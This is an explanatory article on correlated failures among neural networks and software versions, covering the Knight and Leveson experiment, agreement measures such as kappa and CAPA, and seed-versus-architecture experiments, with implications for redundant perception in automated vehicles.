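# Correlated errors among neural networks with different architectures, random seeds and training data

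## What is correlated failure, and why does redundancy depend on it?

Correlated failure is the tendency of two or more systems to fail together more often than their separate failure rates would predict. It weakens redundancy, the practice of giving several components the same job so that the failure of any one does no harm. Aircraft, railway signals and nuclear reactors have used redundant equipment for decades, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) counts redundancy among the three main strategies for making automated vehicles safe. The redundant components in these vehicles often include neural networks, which use sensor data to identify what is on the road. If two networks make the same mistakes, using both is hardly safer than using one.

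An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bicycle" or "truck". Its output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time, so that the output moves closer to the correct label. An object detector finds every object of interest in a picture, draws a box around each and labels it. Besides choosing the wrong label, which is the only error a classifier can make, a detector can miss an object or report one that is not there.

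Two networks built for the same task can differ in many ways. The smallest difference is the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The networks can also have different training settings, such as how far the weights move at each correction, or different architectures, meaning the layout of their layers and connections. A convolutional network scans an image with small filters, while a vision transformer cuts it into patches and relates each patch to the others. The training objective, the quantity that training optimises, can differ too, with one network learning to predict labels and another to match pictures to captions. So can the training data and the sensor. Lidar, for example, measures distance with laser pulses, so it gives a network different physical evidence from a camera's. *Mitigating potential deviations*,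 practical guidance for automated vehicles by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, recommends several of these differences as sources of diversity.

### Joint failure and the product rule

An error event is a wrong output from one network on one input. Wrong outputs are coded 1 and right outputs 0. A joint failure occurs when two or more networks are wrong on the same input, even if their wrong answers differ. Two networks fail independently if the probability of a joint failure equals the product of their separate failure probabilities, so learning that one has failed doesn't change the probability that the other has.

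Take a car with two channels, a channel being one complete path from sensor to output. Channel A is a camera with its network, channel B a lidar with its own, and each misses 1 object in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same object with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or once in a million. The two miss rates alone do not guarantee this. What always holds is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

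and the conditional probability at the end can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If B misses everything that A misses, the joint rate is 1 in 1,000 and the second channel has added nothing. Even a small overlap is expensive. If B misses only one in a hundred of the objects that A misses, the joint rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times what the product rule gives.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, splits the joint failure probability into the probability of a common-cause event that defeats both barriers at once and the product of the barriers' remaining independent failure probabilities. Suppose that a shared cause, such as a failed power supply, makes both channels miss 1 object in 100,000, and that each channel otherwise misses 1 in 1,000 independently. The joint failure rate is then about 11 in a million, of which 10 come from the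 shared cause. Halving the independent miss rate of both channels would only lower the total to about 10.25 in a million.

The product rule saves a lot of testing, but it is justified only if somebody has established that the failures are independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, estimated that 99% confidence in a failure rate no worse than 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure, and that 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. At that rate, one in a million would require about 4.6 million trials, whereas the product rule would require only two tests of 4,600. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot establish independence for separately written programs at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

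### Backups, votes and false alarms

The effect of a joint failure depends on how the system combines its channels. In a one-out-of-two system, either channel can trigger the protective action, so the system fails only when both channels fail. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a plant protection system in which two computers monitor the plant and either can shut it down. A three-channel voting system follows the majority, so two failures are enough to defeat it. If the three channels are independent and each fails once in 1,000 times, the majority would fail about 3 times in a million, because any of the three pairs can fail together.

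A voter may still detect the failure when two channels give different wrong answers, because no answer has a majority. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether an object is present, two channels that are both wrong always give the same answer.

Some systems compare two channels and switch to a safe state whenever their outputs differ. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs side by side and turned the lights red if the results did not match. This works well for trains because they can wait at a red light, but a car in fast traffic has no equally harmless default.

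For a detector, the rule for combining channels trades missed objects against false alarms. Suppose that each channel misses 1 object in 1,000 and reports a nonexistent object in 1 frame in 1,000, and that all these errors are independent. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an object, it misses only one object in a million, but it brakes for nothing in almost 2 frames per 1,000, and braking hard for nothing can itself cause a collision. If it brakes only when both channels report an object, false alarms fall to one frame in a million, but it misses almost 2 objects in 1,000, more than a single channel would.

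*Fusion or Confusion?* (2026) documents a similar trade-off in cars that combine their own sensor data with data from other vehicles. As more vehicles shared data, the combined system detected real objects better but was also more likely to report ghost objects, mainly when sensor noise and satellite-positioning errors were large. An analysis that tracks only missed objects will not capture this added risk. The worked example in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025), a perception system with two redundant sensor types, uses the rate of missed objects as its indicator.

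### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers ran into shared errors long before cars used neural networks. A copy of a program has the same bugs as the original, as Avizienis (1990) points out in *Software Fault Tolerance*, so running a second copy gives no protection against them. From the mid-1970s, Algirdas Avizienis's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, without contact, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. All the versions then run on every input, and a voter picks the consensus answer.

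In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have filtered out the bugs that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the 241 values in each output with those of a trusted reference program. They counted any discrepancy as a failure.

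Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment and a recent repeat of it. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

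In one of the starker cases in their table of shared failures, a Virginia program failed 323 times in a million tests and an Irvine program failed 936 times. The product rule predicts 0.3 joint failures, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed, even though the two programmers studied at different universities.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one tested only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that apparently different logical errors also produced correlated failures, because certain inputs were difficult for several parts of the solution. Variation in input difficulty later became the main theoretical explanation of shared errors.

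### The dispute

Avizienis rejected the study. He argued that it measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", because true N-version programming requires strict isolation rules and a controlled communication protocol, and the paper documented neither. Some of his former students added that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that joint failures should count against a voting system only when the versions give similar wrong answers.

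In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that they had followed the method as Avizienis published it, and that some of their programmers worked 3,000 miles apart. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published, although they conceded that one of those comparisons might be unfair because its inputs may have been unusually hard. A later UCLA study that was said to contradict them had counted identical bugs, and they found no test of independence in its published papers. They also argued that when wrong answers differ and the voter finds no majority, it delivers no service, which is also a failure by any standard definition. They claimed only that independence did not hold for this problem, and said the result might or might not extend to others.

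Later evidence favours them on the central point. A NASA-led study by Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues examined twenty versions of an aerospace program, written by sixty programmers at four universities. The development method was close to UCLA's, and the versions again did not fail independently. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that an average group of three of those programs, deciding by vote, failed only 4 times less often than a single version.

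The critics' objection about process had some merit, though. In a later flight-control experiment with tighter specifications and much heavier testing, the average group of three versions did about 13 times better than a single version. In a small project with three reactor-protection programs, the gain was close to what independence predicts. Bishop also suspects that the anti-missile task was close to a worst case. Its specification joins many conditions with a logical OR, so a bug in one condition stays hidden whenever another condition is true, and bugs in different programs tend to show up on the same inputs. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Lyu had been one of the original critics.

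Redundancy can still improve reliability when failures are correlated. Littlewood and colleagues note that Knight and Leveson's programs were on average ten times more reliable in voting triples than alone. Some triples, however, did worse than some single programs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students and found the same mixture. Forty-eight programs in three programming languages passed the entry test. At least two of them failed together on 429 of a million inputs, where 115 were expected. The most common bug was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller. Voting cut the mean number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because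 two programs with the same bug outvote one without it.

The same question applies to neural networks, with separate training runs in place of separate programmers. Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers of automated vehicles not to assume independence and to rely, where possible, on experimental data about failure correlation. Such data are fairly easy to get because networks usually err much more often than Knight and Leveson's programs did. If two classifiers each mislabel 1,000 of the same 10,000 test images, we would expect about 100 shared errors if their errors were independent, and anyone with both sets of outputs can count the actual number.

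## How is the overlap between two networks' errors measured?

Researchers compare two networks' errors by running both on the same labelled inputs and counting how often both are right, only one is right, or both are wrong. Suppose image classifiers A and B label the same 1,000 images. Each gets 100 wrong, including 60 that both get wrong.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 860 | 40 | 900 |
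| **A wrong** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, we would expect 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 joint failures, one-sixth of the actual 60. B fails on 10% of all images but on 60% of the images that A gets wrong, so as a backup for A, it would catch only 40 of A's 100 errors.

Three numbers determine the whole table: A's error rate a, B's error rate b, and the share j of images on which both fail. The two error rates and one measure of overlap are therefore usually enough to work out the rest. A correlation published without the error rates is much less useful.

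*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles and Their Relationship with the Ensemble Accuracy* examined ten measures that use only whether each answer is right or wrong, and noted that diversity has no generally accepted formal definition. The choice of measure affects how large the overlap appears. For the table above, the Q statistic, one of the ten, is 0.94, while the correlation is 0.56.

### Error correlation and error consistency

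The error correlation ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two networks' error events. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, use it to study redundant networks for automated driving. The formula takes the joint failures in excess of the product rule and divides them by the two standard deviations:

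ρ = (j − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

In the example, this is (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.56. *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* explains that this number is also called φ when both variables can take only two values. Two error events are independent exactly when their correlation is zero, but variables with more than two values can have zero correlation and still depend on each other.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, κ, to find out whether networks and people stumble over the same images. They borrowed Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two human raters, and applied it to right and wrong answers. A and B are both right or both wrong on 92% of the images. Two independent networks with the same accuracy would agree in this sense on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. κ is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

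κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

It is no accident that κ and ρ come out the same. The observed agreement is 1 − a − b + 2j, and the expected agreement is 1 − a − b + 2ab. Putting both into the formula for κ gives

κ = (j − ab) / ½[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

κ has the same numerator as ρ. The denominator of κ is the arithmetic mean of a(1 − b) and b(1 − a), and the denominator of ρ is their geometric mean. These means are equal when a = b. Otherwise the arithmetic mean is larger, so κ is closer to zero than ρ.

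Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa or the Pearson correlation (φ). Geirhos and colleagues left out the Pearson correlation because they considered it an unsuitable measure of agreement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study of language models that grade text, preferred φ because kappa mixes how often the models err with how dependent their errors are. The choice hardly matters for networks of similar accuracy, but both measures can be misleading when the accuracies differ a lot.

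### Error inconsistency

Error inconsistency, d, is the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two networks is right. In the example it is 80 images in 1,000, or 8%. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) uses this measure because it shows how much an ensemble could gain. Combining the networks changes little when both are right or both are wrong, but when only one is right, the ensemble can give the correct answer if that network is more confident. If the ensemble were right whenever A or B was, it would make 60 errors instead of 100.

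When both networks have the same error rate p, each is alone in its error on d/2 of the inputs, so j = p − d/2. The correlation then becomes

ρ = (p − d/2 − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

Independent networks would have an error inconsistency of 2p(1 − p). Here that is 18%, and 1 − 8/18 again gives 0.56.

Because this benchmark depends on p, the same inconsistency can correspond to very different correlations. If d is 8%, ρ is 0.84 for networks that are wrong half the time, 0.56 at an error rate of 10%, and 0.16 at 5%. Medical statisticians know this effect from comparing two doctors' diagnoses. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes how kappa changes with the prevalence of the condition. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues largely avoided the problem by comparing mainly networks with accuracies between 74% and 78%. Within that range, independent networks would differ on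 34% to 38% of the images.

### Do the wrong answers match?

All the measures so far count a joint failure the same way whether both networks answer "bus" or one answers "bus" and the other "tree". But a voter can sometimes detect a joint failure when the answers conflict.

The simplest remedy is to look only at the questions that both networks get wrong and measure how often their wrong answers match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses this agreement rate for models that answer multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models agree on many questions just because both are right, so the rate excludes those questions. If A and B are both wrong on 60 questions and give the same wrong label on 45 of them, the rate is 75%. With ten possible labels, networks that chose among the nine wrong ones at random would match about 11% of the time. With four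 options, as in one of the datasets Kim and colleagues used, they would match a third of the time.

That baseline is easy to exceed, because some wrong labels are much more likely than others. A blurred truck looks more like a bus than like a frog, so any two networks that pick up its rough shape will agree more than 11% of the time. The agreement rate also doesn't measure how often both networks fail on the same image. If two networks both fail on only one image and give it the same wrong label, their agreement rate is 100%.

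*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) for language models, which give each option in a multiple-choice question a probability. CAPA has the same form as κ, but it compares the answers themselves and takes the probabilities into account.

1. **Observed agreement.** For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for every option and add up the products, then average over all questions. The result is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the models' probabilities would match.
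2. **Chance agreement.** Let u and v be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. Independent models would both choose it with probability uv. Both would choose a wrong option with probability (1 − u)(1 − v), and if they spread their errors evenly over the K − 1 wrong options, those answers would match once in K − 1 times. The chance agreement is therefore uv + (1 − u)(1 − v)/(K − 1). If K varies between questions, the formula uses the average of 1/(K − 1).
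3. **CAPA.** Subtract the chance agreement from the observed agreement, and divide by 1 minus the chance agreement.

If a classifier outputs only a label, CAPA assigns that label a probability of 1. With ten labels and 45 matching wrong answers, A and B have an observed agreement of 0.905 and a chance agreement of 0.811, so CAPA is 0.50. This is a little lower than κ because CAPA counts the 15 joint failures with different wrong answers as disagreements. If none of the wrong answers matched, CAPA would fall to 0.26. With only two possible labels, wrong answers always match, so CAPA equals κ.

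Probabilities can make a much bigger difference. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models answer two questions with two options each. Both prefer the first option each time, which is right for the first question and wrong for the second. Their errors coincide perfectly, so κ is 1. CAPA is 0.21 because it takes into account the probabilities the models give their choices, which are 0.9 and 0.8 for one model and 0.7 and 0.6 for the other.

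Goel and colleagues conclude that κ overestimates the similarity. That is doubtful for redundant channels, because a car acts on the label, and both labels were wrong. CAPA can be low even for two identical models, so a low CAPA is not evidence that errors are independent. For example, if a model always gives one of two options a probability of 0.6 and is right half the time, its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is 0.04, although the two always fail together.

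### More than two networks

For a larger group, researchers often convert the average correlation into an effective number of independent members. The idea comes from survey statistics, where interviewing ten people from one household yields less information than interviewing ten strangers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the derivation for a panel of AI judges. If N networks have the same error rate p and an average pairwise correlation ρ, the share of them that is wrong on an input has the variance

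p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For M independent networks it would be p(1 − p)/M. The two are equal when

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The average of ten networks whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 has the same variance as the average of 1.7 independent ones. Adding more networks barely helps, because the effective number of independent networks, M, cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Here that limit is 1.8. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models from seven model families, which gives an effective number of 2.2 and a limit of about 2.6.

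The formula works best when all pairs are about equally correlated. Kohli checked this by dividing N by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which does not require equal correlations, and got almost the same result. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula gives a true ratio of variances for the raw errors only if every member's errors have the same variance.

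A more serious limitation is that the effective number describes the variance of an average, while a redundant system depends on particular combinations of failures. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. In one of their tests, three leading language models with an effective number of 1.4 were right on 93.3% of the items. A panel of eleven, which included weaker models, had an effective number of 3.8 but was right on only 91.5%.

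The problem remains even when all members are equally accurate. If three networks each fail on 100 of 1,000 images and every pair shares 60 failures, the effective number is 1.4. All three might fail on the same 60 images, with each failing alone on another 40. Or all three might fail together on only 20 images, with each pair sharing another 40 failures. If the system needs only one correct network, it fails on 60 images in the first case and 20 in the second. If it takes a majority vote, it fails when at least two networks are wrong, which happens on 60 images in the first case and 140 in the second. In the second case, the vote would be less reliable than a single network, which fails on 100. Engineers assessing a three-network system therefore have to count triple failures as well as pairwise ones.

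### How accuracy distorts the numbers

When two networks differ in accuracy, neither ρ nor κ can reach 1. Suppose A still fails on 100 images and B now fails on 200, including all of A's 100. B can no longer correct any of A's errors, yet ρ is only 0.67 and κ only 0.62. If A fails on just 10 images and B on 200 that include those 10, ρ drops to 0.20 and κ to 0.08. In both cases, the two-channel system fails exactly as often as A alone, but someone who saw only the κ of 0.08 might think the two networks were almost independent.

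The networks' error rates also limit how low κ can go. Two networks that each fail on 10% of the images and never fail on the same image have a κ of −0.11. A κ of −1 is possible only if each network fails on exactly the half of the images that the other gets right.

The measures are uninformative or undefined when either network has perfect accuracy. If neither network makes an error, the formula for κ divides zero by zero. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if only one network is perfect, κ is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy. The correlation is undefined in both cases because the standard deviation of a perfect network's errors is zero.

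For safety, the most important distortion arises when errors are rare. With equal error rates, the formula for ρ can be rearranged to

j = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term, p², comes from the product rule, and the second is the amount added by correlation. As p falls, p² shrinks much faster than the second term. The table keeps ρ at 0.56 and changes only the error rate.

| Error rate of each network | Joint failures per million if independent | Joint failures per million at ρ = 0.56 | Ratio | Chance that B fails when A does |
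|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 60,000 | 6 | 60% |
| 1% | 100 | 5,600 | 56 | 56% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 556 | 556 | 56% |

The values in the last column barely change. When errors are rare and both networks make them equally often, ρ is approximately the probability that the second network fails when the first has failed, so it is easy to interpret. But the ratio to the product rule grows without limit as the networks improve.

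In Hossain and colleagues' data, three language models from different companies, each right on 91% to 93% of the items, had an average error correlation of 0.56 and erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On a harder dataset, the correlation was 0.60, but the models were right only 71% of the time. At that accuracy, the formula gives a ratio of about 2.5.

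Even at a correlation of ρ = 0.01, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 times would fail together about 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that ρ must be about as small as a single channel's failure rate for redundancy to reduce testing by about as much as it would with independent failures.

### How precise are the estimates?

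Klein and colleagues interpret κ as the probability that the second network copies the first one's result, right or wrong, in a model where it otherwise errs independently at the same rate. In the example, B would copy 55.6 of A's 100 errors and err by chance on 4.4 of the remaining 44.4 images, which gives the 60 joint failures. The copying is hypothetical, since real networks can produce the same table without any contact.

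When the accuracies differ, κ is the copying probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch and on which network copies the other. For example, if B fails on 200 images, including all 100 that A fails on, κ is 0.62. B could have copied 89% of A's results and failed on everything else, or A could have copied half of B's results and got everything else right. The factor is 1 if the network being copied is right exactly half the time.

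Klein and colleagues used the model to simulate pairs of classifiers with a known κ and see how much the estimates vary. For existing data, they recommend the bootstrap. Each round draws as many images as the original test had, at random and with repeats, keeps each image's two results together, and recalculates κ. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the values form a confidence interval. For A and B on 1,000 images, the interval would run from roughly 0.47 to 0.64.

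In the simulations, the true κ was 0.5 and both classifiers had the same accuracy. With 400 trials, the interval for κ was still about 0.2 wide, and it was wider when the classifiers were nearly perfect. With few trials and few errors, the estimates were too low on average, because in some samples one classifier made no errors, which gave κ = 0.

Klein and colleagues then calculated confidence intervals for a well-known 2021 benchmark, which had ranked 52 networks by their error consistency with human observers on distorted images but had not reported intervals. They confirmed the main finding that people agree with one another more than networks agree with people. But every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, and Klein and colleagues judged many of the reported differences to be statistically insignificant. In Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks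 by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have been second in error consistency. The Brain-Score intervals are rougher, because the individual answers were no longer available and had to be simulated. Requiring that intervals not overlap is also a strict test, since two values can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap a little.

They advise using at least 1,000 trials per classifier and aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%. This is sensible for comparing networks with people, but a car's perception system should be far more accurate. When networks make few errors, the estimate of ρ is imprecise even on a large test set. If two networks each fail on 10 of 10,000 images, ρ is almost exactly 0 when they share none of those failures and 0.10 when they share one.

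Disproving independence takes far fewer test inputs than showing that ρ is small enough to use the product rule. With 1,000 images and enough errors, a standard chi-squared test rejects independence at the 5% level once ρ exceeds about 0.06. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that two channels that each fail on one input in 1,000 would need about 2.7 million test inputs to show with 95% confidence that ρ is below 0.001, even if ρ is really zero. Testing the combined system directly for a failure rate of one in a million would take about 3 million inputs without a joint failure, so measuring ρ instead saves very little testing.

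## Do a new random seed or a different architecture change the errors?

A developer who wants a second network for a redundant channel can retrain the same design with a new seed or switch to another architecture. Switching takes more engineering work but seems safer. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) tested whether changing the architecture makes the errors differ more than changing the seed does.

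### One change at a time

Meding and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on ImageNet, which has about a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They then trained variants that each differed from this base network in one respect, and a last group that combined several changes. They calculated the error consistency κ between the base network and each variant on ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 images not used in training.

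| What changed | Details | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | New seed | 5 |
| Data order | New seed for the order of the images | 5 |
| Hardware randomness | Graphics card free to round differently in each run | 5 |
| Learning rate (step size) | About 0.15 instead of 0.1 | 5 |
| Batch size | A correction after every 128 images instead of 256 | 1 |
| Optimiser | A variant of the same correction rule (Nesterov momentum) | 1 |
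| Training length | 1 or 10 extra passes through the data | 2 |
| Architecture | DenseNet-121 | 1 |
| Amount of data | Half of the training images | 1 |
| Several at once | Architecture, optimiser, learning rate, data order and starting weights | 5 |

They also trained two networks on separate halves of the training images and compared them with each other.

κ was about 0.7 in every comparison. Switching to another architecture had no more effect than letting the graphics card round its sums differently. The networks were wrong on 31% of the images on average. At that error rate, a κ of 0.7 means that two networks fail together on about 12,300 of the 50,000 images, where independence predicts about 4,800. When the base network is wrong, the other one is wrong too 79% of the time.

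Differences in accuracy limit how high κ can go, but they hardly matter here, because all the networks were right on 66% to 71% of the images. Even for the two networks whose accuracy differed most, κ could have reached 0.87. The test set is large enough to keep the sampling error of κ below 0.01. The result held when Meding and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other base networks, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121. They also found similarly high κ on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

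The changes were modest, though. The only other architecture tested was DenseNet-121, which, like the original, is a convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers. The new learning rate was only 1.5 times the old one. The experiment therefore shows that a developer gains nothing by switching to a similar architecture, but it doesn't show whether a less similar one would help.

### Sixty-six ImageNet models

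Mania, Miller and colleagues found a similar result across a wider range of architectures in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), which compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet and DenseNet models. They suspected that researchers could reuse the same test images for years without misleading themselves because the models were all rather alike.

For each of the 2,145 pairs, they measured how often the two models were both right or both wrong. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the errors were independent. Mania and Sra (2020) later described this gap of 23 percentage points as approximately 0.25 in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* The two averages correspond to a κ of about 0.6. This is a little lower than in the controlled experiment, but the 66 models also differed more in accuracy.

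All 66 models were wrong on the same 4.7% of the images, or about 2,350. Their average error rate was 24%, so if their errors were independent, they would practically never all fail on the same image.

For each pair of the same models, Mania and Sra measured the share of all images that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. It was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three-quarters of them. If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made errors independently, the share would be 14%. The share also shrank as the gap in accuracy widened, so a much weaker network can correct very few of a strong network's errors.

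At the same κ, shared errors exceed the product rule's prediction by a larger factor when the networks are more accurate. Mania and colleagues also ran an automated architecture search on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and picked twenty of the candidates at random. These were right on 96.8% of the images on average, and a typical pair was both right or both wrong on 97.5%. κ is again about 0.6, but both networks in such a pair are wrong on about 2% of the images, 19 times as often as the product rule predicts.

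### What a new seed changes

A rounding difference in the hardware changes the errors as much as a new architecture does, because training amplifies tiny differences. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 700 times. In each group of 100 runs, they varied one source of randomness, or one combination of sources, and held the others fixed. Whatever they varied, two networks from the same group gave different labels to between 10.5% and 10.7% of the test images.

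In another 100 runs, they changed only one starting weight, by the smallest amount the computer could represent. Two of these networks still disagreed on 10.6% of the images. In one example, the altered network's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than the original's after three passes through the data, although both finished at about 90%.

Hardware randomness therefore changes the errors as much as a new seed does. The controlled experiment by Meding and colleagues in effect compared a new architecture with a new seed, and the new architecture changed the errors no more than the new seed did.

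Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that changing the starting weights made more difference than changing the data order, whereas Summers and Dinneen found almost no difference between the two. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, report that small disturbances early in training reliably make two otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this sensitivity fades quickly. Summers and Dinneen still got nearly the full variation when they introduced randomness after 50 of 500 passes. The two results may be compatible, because Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness until the end of training.

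Training again from different starting weights produces a network that makes different predictions. Fort and colleagues compared networks from separate runs with copies saved at different stages of a single run, and with copies made by slightly altering a finished network's weights. Both kinds of copies made similar predictions. Networks with different starting weights disagreed much more, so saving several versions from one run is a poor substitute for training again.

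Even so, the networks from separate runs did not differ as much as they would have if their predictions had been uncorrelated. Fort and colleagues derived a formula for that limit. For two networks with accuracy a on a task with ten classes, it is

2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² × 8/9

The first term covers images that exactly one network gets right, and the second covers images that both get wrong with different labels. At 90% accuracy, the limit is 18.9%. Summers and Dinneen's networks had that accuracy and disagreed on only 10.7% of images.

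### Disagreement is about as common as error

If two networks have the same error rate, their disagreement rate can be anything from zero to twice that error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that it is usually close to the error rate. They trained pairs of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When the networks in a pair differed only in starting weights or data order, the disagreement rate was typically between 0.77 and 1 times the error rate. Training them on separate halves of the data raised the disagreement rate only slightly, to between 1 and 1.1 times the error rate.

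Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. In a calibrated ensemble, a label that 70% of the networks choose is correct 70% of the time. The correct label then behaves like the answer of one more network, so a network disagrees with the correct label about as often as it disagrees with another network. They found that their ensembles were approximately calibrated, but did not prove that ensembles have to be.

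If two networks disagree on no more inputs than each gets wrong, they share at least half of their errors, which limits how much redundancy helps. The joint failure rate is then at least half the error rate, while the product rule gives the square of the error rate. For an error rate of 10%, that is at least 5% instead of 1%, and for an error rate of 1%, at least 0.5% instead of 0.01%.

This gap becomes wide on an easy task such as recognizing handwritten digits. Summers and Dinneen's networks classified 99.14% of the digits correctly and disagreed on 0.56%. Each network therefore makes about 86 errors in 10,000 digits, and any two networks share at least 58 of them. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to share less than one.

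### Why averaging still raises accuracy

Researchers often combine networks from different seeds by averaging the probabilities they give to each label. Suppose one network, given a picture of a truck, assigns 55% to "bus" and 45% to "truck", while two others assign 80% to "truck". The average for "truck" is 68%, so the ensemble labels the picture correctly.

In Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 experiment, averaging two networks raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Going from two to four added another 0.9 points, and going from four to eight added 0.4. Eight networks reduced the error rate from 10% to about 6.9%, and going from ten to twenty added only 0.2 points of accuracy. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of three networks would have reduced the error rate to 2.8%.

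A new seed rarely produces a better network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that accuracy varies between runs on a particular test set, but hardly at all on the wider population the test images come from. An unusually good result from one seed is mostly luck with the test images, so a developer gains more from averaging several networks than from picking the best one.

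The networks may differ because each run learns a somewhat different set of visual patterns. In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) trained 20 ResNet-18s on overlapping random samples of CIFAR-10 and extracted 50 patterns from the last internal layer of each. After they merged strongly correlated patterns, 680 of the 1,000 remained. The more patterns two networks had in common, the higher the minimum share of errors they had in common.

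Reseeding can also help a system that only compares two outputs. Two of Summers and Dinneen's ImageNet networks, which had an error rate of 28%, gave different labels to 20.7% of the images. If their κ was 0.7, as in the controlled experiment, exactly one of them was right on about 12% of the images, and both were wrong but gave different labels on about 9%. Comparing their labels could therefore detect almost 40% of their joint failures. This proportion, which would be zero on a yes-or-no question, is probably so high because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them easy to confuse.

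### Vision transformers and current models

The results from 2019 to 2021 come from older networks, such as AlexNet (2012) and the first ResNets (2015), which are far less accurate than today's best classifiers. Most of these networks were also convolutional, so we can learn little from them about whether a vision transformer makes different errors.

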